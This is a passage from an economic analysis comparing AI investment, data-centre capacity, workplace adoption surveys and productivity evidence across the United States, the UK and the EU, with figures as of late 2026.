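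Adding that spending to the start-ups' money would not give a reliable total. AI companies use much of what they raise to rent computing power from the hyperscalers, so the total could count the same dollar twice. Some of the money also goes on wages, not on equipment or buildings. The hyperscalers also spend abroad. Google, for example, plans to invest $6.4 billion in German data centres and cloud infrastructure between 2026 and 2029. Comparing the $5.9 billion for the UK directly with the $800 billion for the hyperscalers would be misleading because the figures measure such different things.

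### Chips and data centres

Counting chips avoids having to decide which companies to include. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip launched in 2022. According to the tracker, the United States has 58,000 H100-equivalents per million people and the EU has 3,100. The United States has 72% of the world's AI computing power, the EU 5.1% and the UK 1.2%. With about 69 million people, the UK has roughly 4,800 H100-equivalents per million, about 50% more than the EU but a twelfth of the American level.

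Chips are often in a different country from their owners. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, includes a database that uses customs and production records to estimate where chips are. In a separate dataset, Epoch AI finds that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Other American companies also own chips, so the tracker's 72% for the United States looks too low to be a count by owner. The tracker's figures therefore probably describe location, and the EU's 5% would include chips that American companies have installed there.

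Europe does better on data centres than on chips. In 2025 the EU had 12 gigawatts of IT capacity, the electrical power available to the computers themselves, and the United States had 39. The tracker puts the EU's total at 31% of the American level, but per person the EU has only about 23% as much. That is still much higher than the figure for chips, partly because it covers data centres of every kind, including those that store email or host websites. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that a traditional rack of servers often draws 5 to 10 kilowatts, whereas a rack of current AI systems can draw well over 100. Many existing buildings can't accommodate AI equipment without extensive work, so Europe's older capacity is only a partial substitute for data centres built for AI.

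The American lead is likely to grow. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the United States will complete 183 gigawatts of new data centres by 2032, including power for cooling and other overheads. On his assumptions, about 150 gigawatts of this would be IT capacity, nearly four times the country's IT capacity in 2025. The total cost, including work on projects that open later, would average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. Relative to the economy, this boom would be bigger than those in canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecommunications.

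European companies can use AI even though Europe has few chips, because they can rent computing power from data centres in other countries. On the tracker's measures of use, the EU is level with the United States or slightly ahead. The shortage of chips matters more for AI-producing industries, because a data centre's output counts in the country where it stands.

### Why national accounts do not identify AI investment

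Statisticians classify investment by the industry that buys an asset and by the type of asset, such as software, computer hardware or buildings. Neither classification separates AI from other investment. The same server may train an AI model one month and process payrolls the next, and a new version of an office program may include an AI assistant that many staff never use. A company's subscription to an AI service usually counts as an input rather than as investment. The new international standard for national accounts, agreed in 2025, calls for estimates of AI investment, but statistical offices have not settled how to produce them.

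One workaround is to take ordinary investment figures and estimate what share of each relates to AI. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* describes one such method, which the OECD developed with the European Commission. The shares come mainly from patents. If a tenth of a country's IT patents concern AI, for instance, the method counts a tenth of the country's spending on computers and software as AI investment. It also includes part of the pay of IT specialists and university teachers, and part of companies' spending on training, branding, design and organisation.

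On this basis, the EU invested €257 billion in AI in 2023, about 1.5% of its GDP. Companies and other private organisations provided 73% of this. An alternative version of the estimate, €294 billion, is more than twice the venture capital that AI companies received worldwide that year.

The OECD compares countries only on research, data and equipment, but even on these its results are a long way from 5%. It estimates that AI research and development came to roughly €90 billion in the United States and €10 billion each in Germany, Japan and the UK. Relative to GDP, the UK was at about nine tenths of the American level and Germany at two thirds. These figures are heavily rounded and predate the American surge of 2025. The method is also weakest for data centres, where the current boom is concentrated, because a company can fill one with AI servers without filing any patents. The estimates seem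 more useful for showing that Europe does a good deal of AI research than for measuring today's investment gap.

### Sorting British investment by closeness to AI

The ONS publishes annual UK investment figures for 62 industry groups and 10 types of asset, which gives 620 combinations. In November 2026 the economist Tera Allas labelled each combination as probably, possibly or unlikely to be related to AI, and put housing in a separate category.

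She first considered the type of asset. She classed vehicles, livestock and other cultivated assets, and intellectual property such as films and mineral exploration as unlikely to involve AI in any industry. She also classed telecoms equipment, other machinery and non-residential buildings as unlikely, except in computer programming, consultancy and data services. That industry's spending on software, computer hardware and research is "probably" AI-related. Software spending in every other industry is only "possibly" AI-related, and hardware and research elsewhere follow more detailed rules.

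| Group | Growth, 2022–25, % a year after inflation | Share of non-housing investment, 2025 | Share of the rise, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably AI | 13.7 | 2.6% | 13% |
| Possibly AI | 6.4 | about a quarter | two thirds |
| Unlikely to be AI | 0.6 | over 70% | about a fifth |

(Allas gives the growth rates, the 2.6% and the shares of the rise for the first two groups. The other figures follow from them.)

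The "probably AI" group had grown by only 1.7% a year in 2019–22, so its growth sped up sharply around the time ChatGPT appeared. But the group was too small to raise total investment much. AI's share of the rise in investment therefore depends on how much of the "possibly AI" spending was for AI. It is at most 13% if none of that spending was for AI, and about 80% if all of it was.

The upper end of that range is very unlikely. The "possibly AI" group was already growing by 4.2% a year in 2019–22. At that pace it would have grown by 13% over the next three years, roughly two thirds of its actual 20% growth. British companies were buying more software every year before generative AI, and they would have bought much of their 2025 software anyway. Some AI spending may also have replaced spending on other software, which the comparison can't detect. The fastest-growing part of the group is non-residential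 buildings in computing and data services, which may include data centres and so may well reflect AI.

Allas concludes that it is too early to credit AI with a major role in the recovery of British investment. She stresses that her labels describe how closely spending is related to AI and do not show what caused it. Her detailed data also stop at the end of 2025, before some of the strongest signs of an AI effect appeared.

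Reuters' *AI boom is starting to show in UK economy's performance* (2026) reported in August that UK spending on plant and machinery had reached £22.1 billion in the second quarter, just below the record from early 2022, when companies had brought purchases forward because of the timing of tax breaks. An ONS spokesperson attributed the strong spending to IT equipment, particularly computer hardware, but also to government purchases of weapons systems. Andrew Wishart, an economist at the bank Berenberg, thought the increase suggested that companies were building the computing power to run AI. That is a reasonable reading, though computer hardware includes ordinary laptops. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips, so companies may also be spending more on hardware without getting more of it.

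The British increase is still small by American standards. Furman estimates that the US spends about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, on data centres and the equipment in them. The same share of British GDP would be around £75 billion a year, not much less than the £88 billion or so that the UK spends on plant and machinery of all kinds.

### What the building boom adds to GDP

Fortune (2025) reported an early estimate by Furman that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only 4% of GDP. The estimate does not subtract imports. Furman also cautioned that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more.

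Furman estimated in November 2026 that the AI buildout has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, after allowing for imports and higher interest rates. He assumes that 75% of the extra equipment and construction comes from abroad, including about 90% of the computers, 80% of the communications equipment and 10% of the building work. Only the remaining quarter adds directly to American output. In his simulation, the Federal Reserve then raises interest rates in response to the extra demand, which holds back housing and other investment.

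The rise in AI companies' share prices has made people wealthier and more willing to spend. Including this extra spending doubles the effect on GDP to about 0.6% and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. If data-centre investment levels off at the rate it was on course to reach by the end of 2026, the buildout alone would raise GDP by about 0.45% by the end of 2028. If investment instead keeps growing by half a percent of GDP each year, the buildout would raise GDP by 0.7%.

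These estimates may be somewhat low. Furman warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model, which he used for his simulations, tends to show small responses and deals poorly with supply chains and the financial system. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP*, an analysis of 2025 data, suggests that the official accounts miss part of the hyperscalers' spending, and that counting all of it would raise measured GDP by about 0.4%. The logic is sound, because trade figures subtract imported servers when they arrive, so measured GDP is too low if the investment figures miss them. Even with this correction, the boom would have added well under 2% to the level of GDP over about two years.

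A data centre in the UK would add to British GDP in much the same way. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, including $5.6 billion for computers and other IT equipment. If Furman's import shares applied, about $5.3 billion would pay for imports and $2.9 billion for domestic work. The UK would probably import at least as large a share, since it makes few of the chips. Once open, the campus would raise UK output by the value of the computing it sold, but if an American company owned it, the profits would be American income.

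Europe can raise its output by exporting equipment for AI, without building many data centres itself, although gains of this kind are concentrated in a few places. The Dutch company ASML makes the leading machines for printing advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (2026) attributes a 43% rise in Dutch machinery output between September 2025 and September 2026 to ASML's success.

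The AI boom has greatly widened the investment gap between the United States and Europe, and has also hidden a fall in investment by the rest of American business. Chandler (2026), in *US-Europe Investment Gap Widens Due to AI Surge*, reports an Oxford Economics forecast that private investment will grow by 40% in the United States between 2021 and the end of 2027, after inflation, compared with an average of just under 12% in France, Germany, Italy and the UK. Without AI, American business investment would have fallen since late 2024. Furman finds that construction spending over the past year fell by 22% on factories and by 13% on offices and warehouses.

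### Borrowing and the fall in share prices

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres out of profits from advertising, online shopping and software. Van Nieuwerburgh expects their capital spending in 2026 to exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. They increasingly make up the difference with bonds, long leases and separate companies that borrow to build a data centre and rent it to them. The pace of construction therefore now depends on whether lenders and shareholders remain confident.

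That confidence weakened in the autumn of 2026. Companies on the Nasdaq, the American stock exchange where most large technology firms trade, lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week in November, though prices later partly recovered. A few days after the fall, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's products. Trouble at one firm can then quickly spread to its suppliers and lenders.

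The Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Their debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. Many of these commitments, such as guarantees to the separate companies that own the data centres, do not appear on their balance sheets. The Bank expects AI businesses to need even more finance in 2027.

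The fall in share prices makes the plans less certain, though existing data centres are just as useful. Van Nieuwerburgh's projection averages 3.6% of GDP a year, well above the 2.5% the United States spends now. Meeting it would require lenders to provide much more money just as they have reasons to be cautious. Chips also become obsolete quickly, while some of the loans run for many years.

In Furman's simulation, if the data-centre boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, American growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, without causing a recession. The damage could be larger, because the Federal Reserve model used in the simulation handles financial stress badly, and that is the risk that worries the Bank of England.

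The UK and the EU are exposed to the AI investment boom even though they build little themselves. The Bank thinks borrowing for AI may be pushing up real interest rates around the world, which would make a British factory or a German railway more expensive to finance. If the boom ended, that pressure would ease, but ASML and other European suppliers would lose orders, and American companies might cancel data centres in Europe as well as at home. Europe's AI investment might then rise as a percentage of America's even if Europe invested less than it does now.

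## How widely is AI used at work on each side of the Atlantic?

Europeans can use the same AI tools as Americans at similar prices. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month in the United States and about €20 plus VAT in Europe, and the basic version is free in both. But in early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs, compared with 32% of workers in six European countries, according to surveys by Bick and colleagues. Other published figures put the EU anywhere from far behind the United States to slightly ahead of it, mostly because the surveys cover different groups of people and use different questions.

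### Matched surveys of workers

Bick and colleagues asked workers in the United States, the UK, Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands the same questions. They surveyed about 5,000 people in each country in May and June 2025, and about 3,000 in each in January and February 2026, all employed adults who had worked in the previous week. The researchers defined generative AI, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" They modelled the wording on a computer-use question from US government surveys conducted between 1984 and 2003.

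In 2026 the UK had the highest share of users among the six European countries, at 36%, and Italy the lowest, at 26%. The American share had risen by 3.6 percentage points since the previous summer, compared with rises of 0.1 to 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy. With samples of this size, chance alone could move a country's figure by about two points between rounds, so the American rise looks real, but the other three are too small to distinguish from no change.

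The gap is wider in hours than in users because Americans who use AI also use it for longer. The researchers asked people how many days they had used AI in the previous week and for how long each day, then converted the answers into hours, counting "1–4 hours" as two and a half, for example. Americans spent 5.2% of all working hours using generative AI, or about two hours in a 40-hour week when averaged over users and non-users. That was roughly double the share in the UK, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy.

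These surveys recruited respondents from a commercial online panel, whose members may be keener on technology than other people. The researchers used quotas and weights to match each country's workforce on characteristics such as age, sex and education, but this cannot correct for enthusiasm for technology. However, the rate of ChatGPT use in the American version closely matched the rate in a survey that sampled home addresses at random.

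In Europe the comparison is with Eurostat's household survey, which asks about AI use in the last three months. The two sources differ by less than four percentage points for France, Sweden and the Netherlands, but by about 10 for Germany and 12 or 13 for Italy. Eurostat's figure for Italy looks too low compared with those from other Italian surveys. All these surveys miss AI that people use without noticing, such as the summaries at the top of Google's search results.

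### Why figures for firms disagree

Surveys of firms are harder to compare because the American and European statistical offices ask different questions. The US Census Bureau surveys about 1.2 million employers in rotating groups. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. Eurostat, which surveyed 157,000 firms in early 2025, asks whether a firm uses any of eight AI technologies, such as speech recognition and software that generates text. It then asks what the firm uses AI for, and production is one of the options.

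Production is therefore the only purpose that both surveys cover. Bick and colleagues find that 7% of US firms and 4% of EU firms used AI to produce goods or services in early 2025. Among European countries, only Sweden, at 9%, and Austria were ahead of the United States.

A carmaker that used AI only to write advertisements and sort invoices would count as a user in Eurostat's general figure, but not in its narrower figure for production. In 2025, 20% of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI for any purpose, up from 13.5% in 2024 and 7.7% in 2021, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Some of the latest rise came from Eurostat adding software that creates pictures, video and sound to its list of AI technologies in 2025.

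AI use again varies widely within the EU, from 42% of firms in Denmark to 8.4% in Poland and 5.2% in Romania. Output per worker has recently grown at almost the same rate in Denmark and Poland, so a country that is catching up with richer ones can evidently grow quickly with little AI.

In early 2025, the Census Bureau had no figure for the share of American firms using AI for any purpose. Bick and colleagues estimated it at about 34% from the share using AI in production, based on how the two shares rise together across European countries. But when the Census Bureau broadened its question to "any of its business functions" in November 2025, only 17% of firms reported using AI.

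Firm size does not account for the difference between 34% and 17%. The Census Bureau, unlike Eurostat, includes firms with fewer than ten employees, but a similar gap remains when the researchers drop the smallest American firms. The wording of the survey questions probably matters more. A manager may not think of transcription software as AI until it appears on a list, and more firms reported using AI when the Census Bureau offered a detailed list in an earlier supplement. Eurostat also asks for the person in charge of IT, whereas the Census Bureau does not specify who should answer. A weakness of the 34% estimate is that it relies on the assumption that American firms spread AI across their departments in the same way as European ones.

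Whether Europe appears to lag depends largely on which of these two American figures is used. The European Policy Innovation Council's tracker puts business use of AI in the EU at 101% of the American level. If its European figure is Eurostat's 20%, its American figure must be about 19.8%, which is close to the Census Bureau's count and far below the 34%. The apparent parity would then come from comparing Eurostat's survey, which lists eight technologies for firms to consider, with the Census Bureau's, which asks a single general question.

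| Measure | United States | Europe | Europe as % of US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers using generative AI, early 2026 | 43% | 32% (six countries) | 74 |
| Firms using AI in production, early 2025 | 7% | 4% (EU) | about 60 |
| Firms using AI for any purpose, early 2025 | 34% (estimate) | 20% (EU) | about 60 |
| Firms using AI, tracker's comparison | – | – | 101 |

The tracker also puts individuals' use of generative AI in the EU at 109% of the American level, based on a Microsoft estimate. This conflicts with Bick and colleagues, who found that Americans used AI more than people in all six European countries, even outside work. Those six include some of the EU's richest members, so adding the rest would probably widen the gap. According to the tracker, definitions differ between its sources, and surveys that use the same question in every country seem a better guide.

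Surveys of executives give much higher figures. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia, and found that 78% of American firms, 71% of British firms and 65% of German firms used AI. Eurostat's figure for Germany is 26%. The researchers gave executives a list of technologies much like Eurostat's, so the wording explains little of the difference. But they weighted firms by number of employees, and without that weighting the American figure falls to 69%. Large companies are also heavily over-represented in the American sample, and executives had to describe their own use of AI first, which may have led some to count their own use as the firm's. These figures are therefore a poor measure of the share of all firms that use AI, but the three countries rank in the same order as in the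 worker surveys.

### The British figures

British surveys published in 2026 put the share of firms using AI at anywhere from 25% to 71%, with the highest figure coming from executives. The ONS includes questions about AI in its regular business survey. Interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses between January and April for the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) gives a figure only for firms that handle digitised data. The British Chambers of Commerce surveyed 668 firms online, 94% of them with fewer than 250 staff, according to ISER's *Major jump in tech adoption*.

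| Source | Firms covered | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | All sizes | December 2025 | 25% |
| ONS | Fewer than 10 employees | June 2026 | 28% |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Sample of all UK businesses | January–April 2026 | 32% |
| ONS | 10 or more employees | June 2026 | 35% |
| *UK Business Data Survey 2026* | Firms with digitised data | 2025–26 | 41% |
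| Resolution Foundation | All sectors | June 2026 | 46% |
| British Chambers of Commerce | 668 firms, mostly small | January–February 2026 | 54% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Weighted by employees | Published February 2026 | 71% |

Several of these figures are closer than they appear. The 41% applies only to the 86% of businesses that handle digitised data, so the share of all firms is about 35% if the rest use no AI. The ONS figures vary mainly with firm size, rising to 49% among firms with 250 or more employees.

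The 46% comes from *Forget the hype and gloom*, the Resolution Foundation's press release for its August outlook, which reports that use doubled from 23% in September and October 2023. Both dates match rounds of the ONS survey, so the foundation probably reworked the same data. Giving larger firms more weight would raise the result, which may explain much of the difference from the ONS's 35%.

The Chambers' figure is the least reliable estimate for the whole country, because firms that choose to answer a questionnaire about AI are likely to be more interested in it than those that don't. Its trend is more informative. The figure was 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, according to IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026). Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026) reports that use doubled from 16% to 32% in a year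 in the government's survey. Among firms with ten or more employees, use rose from 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026, according to the ONS.

At that speed, comparing surveys taken a few months apart can create a false gap between countries. Eurostat's 20% dates from early 2025, more than a year before the ONS's 35%. If British use rose steadily, it was roughly 24% in early 2025. On that estimate, British firms were about level with German ones and about 4 points ahead of the EU average, compared with 15 points in the headline figures.

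The share of British workers who use AI depends just as much on what the survey asks. In the ONS's household survey of May and June 2026, 55% of people in work reported using AI for work or education. A few months earlier, 36% reported using it for their job in the survey by Bick and colleagues. The ONS figure includes workers who use AI for education but not in their job.

### Any use and intensive use

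A firm counts as a user whether one employee occasionally asks a chatbot for advice or the whole business runs on AI. In June 2026 the ONS asked firms for the first time how extensively they used AI. Among users with ten or more employees, only 10% answered "extensively", or 3.5% of all firms of that size. Pittaway and Hunsaker put the share at around one firm in twenty.

| Number of employees | Firms using AI | Users who call it extensive | Extensive users as share of all firms |
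|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 28% | 17% | 4.8% |
| 250 or more | 49% | 9% | 4.4% |

The last column is the product of the other two. Large firms are much more likely than very small ones to use AI, but no more likely to use it extensively. A five-person firm can change how everyone works within a week, while a bank may have one department that relies on AI and fifty that hardly use it. Large firms were also much more likely to be unsure how to answer, so the comparison is rough.

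Other evidence also suggests shallow use. British firms using AI used an average of 1.4 kinds of it in September 2023 and 1.6 in June 2026. The ONS takes this as a sign that AI has not yet transformed most of these firms, but acknowledges that the count is an imperfect measure. A translation agency whose staff work with a language model all day would count as using only one kind. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports on a survey of 1,320 micro and small British firms, in which 21% used AI regularly and 6% had embedded it in daily work across the business.

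In October, The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reported a Eurobarometer survey in which 42% of small and medium-sized EU firms said they used AI or "algorithmic management", meaning software that helps managers with tasks such as scheduling staff or judging performance. Most users called their use limited and experimental. The survey's definition is wider than Eurostat's, since such software need not involve AI. According to Yotzov and colleagues, more than two thirds of senior executives use AI regularly, but senior executives average only 1.5 hours a week with it.

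Firms in British manufacturing, retail and hospitality most commonly get AI through free software, whereas firms in professional services and in information and communication more often buy it. A restaurant that plans its menus with a free chatbot counts as an AI user but adds nothing to AI investment, which is one reason Europe can look much closer to the United States on use than on spending.

### Why Americans use AI more

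Some of the transatlantic gap comes from the kinds of jobs people do. In all seven countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed, AI use was more common among graduates, younger workers, and people in computing jobs or large workplaces. Graduates were on average 25 percentage points more likely to use AI than other workers, and workers aged 45 or under were 14 points more likely than older ones. In the United States, 53% of workers in workplaces with more than 250 employees used AI, compared with 26% in those with fewer than ten. In the smallest workplaces, Americans were not consistently more likely than Europeans to use AI.

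The researchers separate the effect of this mix with a method called an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, after the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder. It splits the gap between a European country and the United States into two parts:

gap = (European mix − US mix) × US rates of use + European mix × (European rates − US rates)

In an invented example, half of American workers are graduates, and 60% of graduates and 26% of other workers use AI, so 43% of all workers do. In a European country, 40% of workers are graduates, and 50% of graduates and 20% of other workers use AI, so 32% of all workers do. If the European country's graduates and other workers used AI at the American rates, 39.6% of its workers would use it. The difference in education levels therefore accounts for 3.4 points of the 11-point gap, and lower use among Europeans with the same education as Americans accounts for the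 other 7.6.

The actual calculation covers employees in both survey rounds and includes age, sex, education, occupation, industry and firm size. The average gap is 10.9 points, and differences in this mix account for 6.1 points, or about 55%. Occupation, industry and firm size explain two thirds of those 6.1 points, and age, sex and education explain the rest. With the American mix, Sweden would have almost the same rate of use as the United States. The UK's mix favours AI use more than the American mix does, so UK workers would use AI less if the UK had the American mix.

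The part of the gap attributed to the mix can still matter and need not be permanent, because the obstacles that keep European companies small may also hold back AI.

The remaining gap almost disappears when the researchers also consider whether employers encourage staff to use AI. The mix and encouragement together account for more than 95% of the gap in five of the six European countries, and 67% in the UK. Encouragement alone accounts for 80% of the average gap. Its share of the British gap must be more than 67%, since the British mix works in the opposite direction. About a third of the British gap is unexplained in these data, but that is only two or three points because the British gap is the smallest.

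Among workers whose employer provided neither AI tools nor training, 47% used AI if their employer encouraged it and 10% if not. Among those given tools but no encouragement or training, 21% used AI. Training made no difference once the researchers controlled for encouragement and tools. In the United States, 42% of employees received both encouragement and tools, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy. About 70% of French and Italian employees received no encouragement, tools or training, compared with 44% of American employees.

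Differences in management seem to explain some of the gap in AI use. The researchers asked workers whether their employer rewarded good performance, promoted people for it and dealt with poor performers. Workers whose employers scored one standard deviation higher on these practices were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI, and the United States had the highest average score. An ONS survey from late 2023 found a similar pattern among British firms. Only 2% of the worst-managed tenth used AI, compared with 20% of the best-managed tenth, and the link held among firms of similar age, size, industry and region.

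Good management appears to increase AI use through the encouragement, tools and training that employers provide, because the management score no longer predicts use among workers who have the same level of all three. This counts against the idea that bonuses and promotions simply push ambitious employees to find AI for themselves. Similarly, American-owned companies in Europe got more from their computers largely because of how they managed people.

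### Does encouragement cause people to use AI?

Bick and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. The calculation shows that the gap would nearly close if European employers encouraged AI use as often as American ones do, and if encouragement increased use as much as the comparison between workers suggests. The surveys cannot establish the second condition because encouragement was not randomly assigned to firms.

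Employers' encouragement may be a result of AI use rather than a cause of it. If half the lawyers in a firm already use ChatGPT, the partners will probably buy licences and tell everyone to use them. Employers also have more reason to promote AI where it is more useful, and broad categories of occupation and industry will not capture all such differences. A publisher of software manuals, for example, has far more to gain from AI than a publisher of poetry, though both are in the same industry.

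Another problem is that the same person reports both the encouragement and the use. Someone who uses AI daily is more likely to remember an email from head office about it than someone who has never tried it. Age, education and sex explain 9–14% of the variation in who uses AI within each country. Adding occupation, industry and firm size raises this to 16–19%, and adding encouragement raises it to 42–47%. It seems unlikely that a manager's attitude matters so much more than the job itself, so part of that last increase may arise because the encouragement question partly measures use.

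Some of the gap in workplace use may reflect a greater willingness among Americans to try AI, rather than encouragement from their employers. Americans were 11–41% more likely than people in the European countries to use generative AI outside work, and countries with more use at home also had more use at work. However, people may also take home habits they learn at work.

Across eight or nine countries, national management scores from 2013–14 correlate closely with firms' use of AI in 2025. This evidence is stronger on timing, because AI cannot have improved management a decade earlier. But richer countries tend to have both better-managed firms and more AI use, and the sample is too small to separate the effect of management from that of wealth. A convincing test would randomly assign some firms to start encouraging AI use while similar firms waited, then compare how much employees in each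 group used it.

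## How much more productive are the workers and firms that use AI?

Researchers have often tested AI by giving a tool to some workers and comparing their output with that of others who worked without it. In eight such studies that Bick and colleagues reviewed, productivity rose by 5% to 96%, and by 31% on average. Gains in whole firms look much smaller. One study of European firms estimated that AI raised productivity by about 4%, and in a survey of executives, 89% reported no effect on their firm's productivity.

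### Trials on single tasks

The best-known trials tested AI tools from 2023 or earlier. Noy and Zhang found that professionals who could use ChatGPT spent 40% less time on writing tasks and produced work of 18% higher quality. Peng and colleagues found that software developers finished coding tasks 55% faster with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents at an American software company and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve about 15% more problems an hour. In a trial with 758 management consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that those with access to GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks and produced work of 40% higher quality.

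Cui and colleagues (2026) ran a larger trial with nearly 5,000 developers at three large companies. Those given AI coding tools completed 26% more tasks. Because the developers were doing their normal jobs, this is better evidence about real work than a test exercise, but it doesn't show whether the extra code was useful to the companies.

Results in other occupations vary widely. According to Bick and colleagues, law students took 12–32% less time on legal tasks, and taxi drivers who followed AI's route suggestions became 5% more productive. Radiologists with a diagnostic tool roughly doubled the number of scans they read each month, with no change in patients' death rates. In every study except the one on radiologists, less experienced or less skilled workers tended to gain most. Hazan (2026) reports in *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* that novices among the customer-support agents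 improved by 35%, while the most experienced hardly improved at all.

The UK government has begun its own trials. The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot with 500 people recruited online, some of whom could use a language model from early 2025. The institute tested them on four activities found in many jobs and scored the quality of each answer.

| Task | Quality | Time taken | Points per minute |
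|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes | +22% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Drafting technical specifications | +23% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Planning and prioritising work | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| Interpreting information for others | no clear change | −42% | +102% |
| Average | +25% | no clear change | +61% |

The averages imply that people with AI also took about a fifth less time (1.25 / 1.61 = 0.78), but the sample was too small to distinguish that saving from chance. The planning task was the only one where AI made no measurable difference. It required open-ended proposals, which the institute thinks AI handles less well than questions with definite answers. But an AI program marked most of the work and agreed least with human markers on this task, so noisy marking may have hidden a gain.

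AI lowered performance in some trials. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also gave their consultants a problem designed to be beyond GPT-4, and those who used it were 19% less likely to reach the right answer. Otis and colleagues gave some Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. Revenue rose by 15% among those who had been doing well and fell by 10% among those who had been doing badly, apparently because the two groups acted on different parts of similar advice.

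In a randomised trial from July 2025, described on Dubach's personal blog, experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then. The mistaken belief matters more here than the slowdown, because much of the evidence on AI at work consists of people's own estimates of the time they save. *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026), an article about research at the Ada Lovelace Institute, criticises some surveys for not letting people answer that a task took longer.

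The worker survey by Bick and colleagues had no answer for people whom AI slowed down. Its lowest option was a saving of "less than 1 hour", which they count as zero. Users reported that each hour spent with AI saved them 0.6 hours of other work, and that AI saved them 5.8% of their working time overall. Bick and colleagues find these estimates plausible because they are broadly in line with the trials. But researchers tend to study tasks where AI seems likely to help, and trials that find no benefit may go unpublished, so both the survey and trial estimates could be too high.

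The gains may also last only as long as workers have the tool. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave some of 573 consultants ChatGPT and training for data-science tasks outside their expertise. Those consultants scored higher on the tasks than colleagues without ChatGPT, though lower than expert data scientists. They were no better than those colleagues at answering technical questions without it. This counts against Sytsma's suggestion that AI could show up in the growth accounts as higher skills.

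### Comparing firms

Firms that use AI tend to be more productive, but that may be because productive firms are quicker to adopt it. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, try to separate these two explanations. They use the European Investment Bank's annual survey of about 12,000 EU firms and 800 American ones from 2019 to 2024, matched to company accounts.

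EU firms that used AI had 16% higher sales per employee than other firms of similar size and age in the same country and industry. Allowing for differences in investment, profit, debt and assets reduces the gap to 2.8%. Better management might explain some of what remains, since well-managed firms might both use AI and sell more. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore classify each EU firm by whether similar American firms use AI, rather than by its own use. They match it to the five most similar American firms in the same industry and size class, based on investment per employee, innovation, the issue of shares or bonds, and formal monitoring of performance. They count the EU firm as an AI user if most of those five use AI.

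The reasoning is that the private strengths of a German engineering firm, or German government policy, cannot affect whether engineering firms in Ohio use AI. By this estimate, AI raises sales per employee by 4.1%, with a wide margin of error, from roughly 0.4% to 7.8%. The estimate falls to 3.4% using value added instead of sales. The gain is a one-off rise in the level of productivity, not an annual rate.

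Part of the 4% may reflect good management rather than AI. Two European firms of the same size and industry get different scores only if they differ in investment, innovation, finance or monitoring, and so resemble different American firms. An innovative, closely monitored firm will tend to match American firms that use AI, but it may be more productive for other reasons, and the final calculation does not control for innovation or monitoring. The survey question also covers "big data analytics" as well as AI, in a period that began three years before ChatGPT, so the result is not an estimate for generative AI.

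Aldasoro and colleagues find no significant effect on the number of employees, and wages per employee are 3.3% higher. They conclude that the gains come from capital deepening, because firms raise output without cutting staff. That doesn't follow, because higher total factor productivity would also let firms raise output with the same workforce, and the calculation already allows for the value of each firm's assets.

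The gain was largest, at 7.9%, in firms with at least 250 employees. The estimates for firms with fewer than 50 employees were negative, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This matters for Europe, where small firms employ a larger share of workers than in the United States.

The finding on jobs may not last. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) uses data from Denmark's central bank, which matched firms' answers about AI to monthly wage records, and compares each firm's employment with its previous trend. By late 2025, employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further behind its trend than at firms that didn't use it, compared with 6% after two years. All of the difference came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people but did not lay off more. Output per worker at those firms rose sharply if they kept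 up their sales, but may not have risen at all if they hired less because business was slow.

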